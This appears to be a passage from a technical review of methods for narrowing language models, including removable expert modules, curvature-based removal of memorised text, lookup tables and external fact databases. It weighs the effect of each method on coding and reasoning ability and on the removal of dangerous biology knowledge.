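The experiment is even less informative about programming, because its figure for general text combines web pages, papers and code. Suppose removing the four subjects had raised the loss on ordinary code by 1%, equivalent in the earlier worked example to losing 18% of the training compute. Code made up 15% of the general text, so the combined loss would have risen by at most about 0.15%. That rise, equivalent to losing 3% of the compute, would have been within the margin of error.

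Routing more of the training text to removable parts seems to do more damage to performance on the rest. When Cloud and colleagues routed up to a fifth of a set of children's stories, performance on the other stories fell in proportion to the amount routed. In GRAM's test on children's stories, the ratio on the remaining topics was about 0.94 with four of the 48 topics in modules, and about 0.88 when the routed topics made up 20% of the training text. It stayed near 0.88 whether that 20% covered four topics or twenty, so the amount of text seems to matter more than the number of modules.

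A developer who wanted to keep only programming would have to put all the web pages, which make up 83% of the general text, into removable modules. If the core learned nothing from them, it would be close to a model trained on code alone, so the experiments that trained such models are a better guide to how well it would program.

Some abilities may also overlap too much for any method to separate. Roland and colleagues point out that filtering would fail in those cases too. Cybersecurity is the obvious concern for a programming model, but their experiment used only research papers as its cybersecurity text. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a model's programming would suffer if its core couldn't learn from code that exploits security flaws.

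### Keeping the parts separate during fine-tuning

Roland and colleagues measured only the loss on text and never trained a GRAM model to follow instructions. Such training could spread dual-use knowledge into the core or make the core depend on a module that the developer later deletes. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) gives a reason to expect difficulties. It describes training specialist modules separately and then combining them, and reports that freezing the shared parameters worked in pretraining but not in later training. Tool use, for example, can introduce new special tokens, which a model can't learn while its shared vocabulary parameters are frozen.

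Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, added removable parts to mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained. They copied the experts that were more active on dangerous text than on general text. They then trained the copies only on dangerous text and the original experts only on general text, while training the router to separate the two kinds of text. After deleting the copies, they used a light round of RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, to remove remaining dangerous knowledge. For fine-tuning, they put the copies back, then deleted them again before release.

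On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

The separation therefore survived fine-tuning fairly well, in a much larger model than any that Roland and colleagues trained. A change of up to 3 points on MMLU could still be a real loss, though some of it may come from MMLU's biology questions. MMLU doesn't test whether a model can write programs or follow long instructions, so a developer of a coding assistant would have to test those separately after deleting the experts.

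## Removing stored facts while keeping reasoning

Filters and removable modules take out a subject, such as virology. A developer could instead try to remove memorised facts on every subject and keep the ability to reason about whatever the user supplies. The resulting model would be narrower and might have spare capacity. In the experiments so far, removing facts has left logical reasoning fairly intact but has damaged arithmetic. Moving some stored knowledge into a lookup table raised coding scores by one to three points at equal size and compute.

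### Finding the weights used for recitation

Language models can recite some of their training text word for word. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights responsible for this in OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a combination of weights moves away from its trained values.

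A small change to the right combination of weights makes the model lose a memorised passage, so the curvature for that passage is high in that direction. But each passage depends on a different combination, and changing any one of them affects only a few passages. The curvature in these directions is therefore almost zero when averaged over many texts. A direction that the model uses for grammar affects nearly every text, so its average curvature stays high. Sorting directions by average curvature thus separates those the model uses for many texts from those it uses for only a few.

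To estimate the curvature, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. For each weight matrix $W$ they recorded the signals going in and the gradients coming back. They then found the main patterns in each, $v_j$ for the signals and $u_i$ for the gradients, with strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$. Every pair of patterns picks out one component of the matrix, and its average curvature is roughly $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The researchers kept the most curved pairs until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest:

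$$W' = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} (u_i^\top W v_j)\, u_i v_j^\top$$

Here $S$ is the set of pairs they kept. They edited two matrices in each of three layers, out of 32, and didn't retrain the model. The curvature calculation needs no labels, but they used examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit.

The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model completed exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, which corresponds to a 6% rise in loss. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that the removal is permanent, and think further training would probably bring some of the memories back.

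### What happened to facts, logic and arithmetic

The table gives some of the edited model's scores, in percent.

| Ability | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Recalling facts | PopQA (less famous subjects) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Using a supplied text | TriviaQA with the relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Using a supplied text | OpenBookQA with the relevant fact | 88.8 | 89.4 |
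| Logic | Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logic | Deducing the order of seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Arithmetic | Multi-step sums | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Computer science | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 26.1 | 26.3 |

The model mostly lost rare facts. Its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% in relative terms, while its accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. The gain on Boolean expressions is only 12 questions out of 250, so it may be due to chance.

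The edit can damage a model's arithmetic while leaving its choice of steps intact. On a GSM8K problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call speculative. The model may have memorised sums much as it memorised capitals, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that hardly anything else uses. Either would have low curvature on average, because most text contains no arithmetic. Measuring curvature on text full of sums could distinguish the two explanations. Shared machinery for addition would then have high average curvature and survive the edit, while separately memorised sums would still have low curvature.

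This matters for programming because the edit may damage any skill that is rare in the text used to measure curvature. A developer could reduce the risk by measuring curvature on code, but programming also involves a lot of recall. The order of arguments in an obscure library function is much more like a chief executive's name than a Boolean expression, so it would probably be among the first things lost. The edited model's good scores with supplied texts suggest that documentation in the prompt could make up for some of the lost recall. The researchers didn't test whether the model could still write programs, and multiple-choice questions about computer science are a poor substitute for that test.

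Some recitation can be removed with less damage to arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues also tried BalancedSubnet, an existing method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to delete. Afterwards, the model scored 61.0% on GSM8K and 76.6% on TriviaQA. But BalancedSubnet removed much less recitation, with the model still reciting 60% of the quotations, and it reduced the score for putting words in alphabetical order from 13.6% to 0.4%.

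Forgetting clearly helped the wanted skill only in an image classifier. The researchers had trained it with random labels on 10% of the pictures, which it could learn only by memorising them. The edit raised its accuracy on new pictures from 67.0% to 71.7%. A classifier trained without the random labels reached 77.2%, so removing the memorised labels worked less well than never training on them. True facts are also less harmful than false labels, and the language model's average score over 27 varied reasoning tasks fell from 49.9% to 47.5% after the edit.

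### A lookup table inside the network

The edit leaves the network the same size, so it can't show what a model would do with the capacity that facts take up. To find out, a developer has to store the facts somewhere else from the start of training. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this called Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University.

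Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary models waste computation on things they could look up. They cite an analysis of how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first layers, the model's representation of "Wales" stands for a country, then for a royal title, and only in the sixth layer for Diana herself.

Engram adds a large table of learned vectors. At each position in the text, the last two or three tokens determine which rows of the table the model fetches. The model then decides how much of the fetched material to use:

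$$\text{output} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v$$

Here $h$ is the model's current representation of the text, $k$ and $v$ are two transformed versions of the fetched vector, and $d$ is the length of $h$. The model rescales $h$ and $k$, then $\sigma$ turns the match between them into a number between 0 and 1, so a phrase that doesn't fit the context adds almost nothing.

The main comparison is unusually fair because both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The baseline was a mixture of experts with 72 specialised experts per layer. The Engram model had 55 and used the saved parameters for a table of 5.7 billion parameters. A third model also had 55 experts per layer but a table of 18.5 billion parameters, which brought its total to 39.5 billion.

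| Test | Experts only | Experts and table | Experts and larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MBPP (coding) | 46.6 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| CruxEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 34.1 | 35.0 | 35.3 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

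Every score rose with the smaller table, but the coding gains were small, and the one on HumanEval was five problems. Tripling the table's size removed most of the HumanEval gain and all of the gain on MBPP. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to too little training for the extra parameters, but chance could also explain it. The gain in general reasoning was larger and appeared in both models.

Recall of facts improved less than reasoning did, which is odd if the table's main benefit is extra storage. Cheng and colleagues think the table instead frees layers for harder work. The fifth layer of the Engram model produced representations most like those of roughly the twelfth layer of the baseline. In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the table got 20–25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token. Larger shares increased the loss because a table can't replace computation.

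Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in the trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The separation is fairly clean, but the network had never worked without the table, so some of the drop may come from disruption rather than lost knowledge. The researchers warn that this disruption adds noise on tasks that mix several abilities, which would include programming. A developer also couldn't get a narrow coding model by removing the table, because the table presumably stores common phrases from code as well as people's names.

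### Facts in a database

People can't read Engram's table, but limited-memory language models store facts as text in an external database, where a developer can inspect, correct or delete them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues built the first of these models from Wikipedia in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025).

A language model first marks the specific facts in each article and turns them into database entries. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, the date becomes the answer to a query for "Napoleon" and "birth date". A new model then trains on text with the queries and answers written into it. It learns to write the query and to continue after the answer, but the loss excludes the answer, so training doesn't push the model to memorise the date. The model still learns general knowledge in the usual way, such as the fact that Napoleon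 had a mother and a birthplace.

The largest model, with 382 million parameters, wrote short biographies in which 31.9% of the claims were accurate, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same articles. Disconnecting the database lowered its accuracy to 12.8%. On a test of completing factual statements, the disconnected model still scored 38.5%, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model, so its weights still held many facts.

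On five tests of language understanding, the two models averaged 37.8% and 37.7%. Guessing would give 30.7%. With scores this close to chance, the tests could miss a moderate gain or loss. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues leave complex reasoning as an open question and didn't test code or mathematics.

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) improved the design in *Co-LMLM*. Their model searches the database directly with its internal representation of the text so far, instead of writing out a query. They also trained it on more varied material, 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. The table shows how their 360-million-parameter model did on two sets of factual questions.

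| Model | TriviaQA | SimpleQA (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 1.3 |
| With the database | 36.9 | 21.7 |
| Database disconnected | 9.2 | 0.5 |

This model keeps fewer facts in its weights than the ordinary one, and Feldman and colleagues report that its language understanding is about the same. The result suggests that facts can be removed without harming language understanding, but it doesn't show that doing so frees capacity for other abilities. If storing facts had been using capacity those abilities needed, a model of equal size that no longer had to store them should have understood language better. Models this small may score too poorly on such tests for an improvement to show. Perplexity fell a lot, but much of the fall could be because the database supplied names and dates that the ordinary model had to predict without it.

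This approach is attractive for safety because a developer can remove a fact by deleting its entry. In a test with invented authors, deleting the entries for some of them made the model forget those authors without harming its other answers. But anyone who has the weights could connect a different database, just as O'Brien and colleagues could restore much of a filtered model's performance by putting the missing paper in the prompt.

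### Facts need parameters and code needs data

If facts take up more room than skills, a model that has to know many facts should need more parameters. Researchers at Meta tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters on nine compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss on the answers to two kinds of test, one that required facts and one that required code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

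With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less data. This trade-off favoured larger models for factual questions and smaller models for code. The training mixture could have caused the difference, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. The researchers varied those shares, though only at the smallest budget. When the share of fact-rich data in one mixture equalled the share of code in another, factual questions still needed a larger model than code did.

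Their explanation is that facts are harder to compress. Unlike a rule of Python syntax, which applies to millions of programs, a birthday applies to only one person. Tests that covered many programming languages also seemed to need larger models than tests of Python alone, perhaps because rare languages are more like separate facts.

A developer who drops the facts should therefore save mainly on parameters. The saving may be smaller than it looks, because the best model size for code also grew as the share of code rose from 11% to more than 80%, so the extra code evidently used some of the freed parameters. Raising the share of code still lowered the loss on coding tests by more than moving up to the next compute budget did with the original mixture. This agrees with the experiments on mixtures, where pure code usually gave the lowest loss on code.

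### A very small model of a very small world

*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) is an extreme case of removing facts. Eldan and Li suspected that small models write badly because they have to learn too many subjects at once. To test this, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a corpus of short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would know, using prompts that included words from a list of about 1,500.

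Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write coherent stories several paragraphs long. GPT-4 gave one with eight layers 7.7 out of 10 for grammar and 8.0 for consistency with the start of the story. It gave GPT-2 Large, a general model with 774 million parameters, 6.4 and 6.0. The small models could also follow simple instructions, such as including certain words or giving the story a bad ending.

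The test favoured the models trained on the corpus, because every prompt was the beginning of a children's story. Besides leaving out facts, the corpus had few rare words and few complicated sentences, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from having less to know.

One of the smallest models, with one million parameters, failed every common-knowledge question. In another prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs, her mother won't let her have a dog, and the model must supply what she asks for instead. In the output of a 2.5-million-parameter model, she asked for a dog again, while in that of a 33-million-parameter model, she asked her father for a cat. The largest model, with about 80 million parameters, came close to GPT-4 on grammar but fell well short of it on creativity.

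Eldan and Li noticed that knowledge of facts depended more on the width of the network, while keeping track of the story depended more on the number of layers. This fits Cheng and colleagues' idea that a lookup table helps by freeing layers. But it doesn't mean a useful programming model could be as small as Eldan and Li's story models, because programs refer to thousands of functions and the people who ask for them don't write in the simple language of picture books.

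### Documents that show how to do something

The same text often contains both facts and methods. A handbook of medicines lists doses, but it may also show how to adjust a dose to a patient's weight. A developer who deletes the handbook from the training data as off-task material also removes that worked calculation.

Ruis, Mozes, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which documents models rely on when they reason. For two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how much each document in a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens had influenced the models' answers. The influential documents were mostly different for each factual question. For mathematical problems of the same type, a document that influenced one answer tended to have a similar influence on the others. Many of the most influential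 documents for these problems demonstrated a method, using formulae or code.

If this is right, deleting documents should affect facts and reasoning differently. Deleting the few pages that state a rare fact removes it, but a method appears on so many pages that a small cut should leave enough of them. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that removing up to a tenth of the documents caused no clear general loss. But a developer who removed everything except programming text might delete nearly all the demonstrations of some methods. We can't tell from these estimates of influence how much ability the model would lose as a result. Measuring that would mean deleting the demonstrations, replacing them with the same amount of other text and retraining the model.

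The harm to programming would depend on whether methods carry over from one task to another. Ruis and colleagues found shared influence among problems of the same type. This is not evidence that a dosage calculation helps a model sort a list. Research on artificial data also suggests the benefits can be narrow. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on particular kinds of sequences generated by simple algorithms improves particular algorithmic skills. Hassid and colleagues' models, trained only on programming problems, did badly at mathematics.

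On the other hand, the warm-up that Jiang and colleagues gave their models on such sequences helped with text, code and mathematics alike, so some structure evidently does carry over. ("Procedural" in these two papers means generated by rules, whereas Ruis and colleagues mean documents that show how to do something.)

Code is full of procedures, so a programming corpus would keep many of them. The methods most at risk are probably those that people explain in prose and rarely write as programs. Two examples are working back from symptoms to a cause and turning a vague complaint into a question with an answer, both of which programmers do when they fix bugs.

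A developer could keep more of these methods by removing less of each document. If only the specific values were left out of the loss, as in the training of the limited-memory models, a model could still learn the handbook's worked calculation without being trained to predict the doses. This wouldn't solve the problem for dangerous biology, where the procedure is often what the developer wants the model not to learn.
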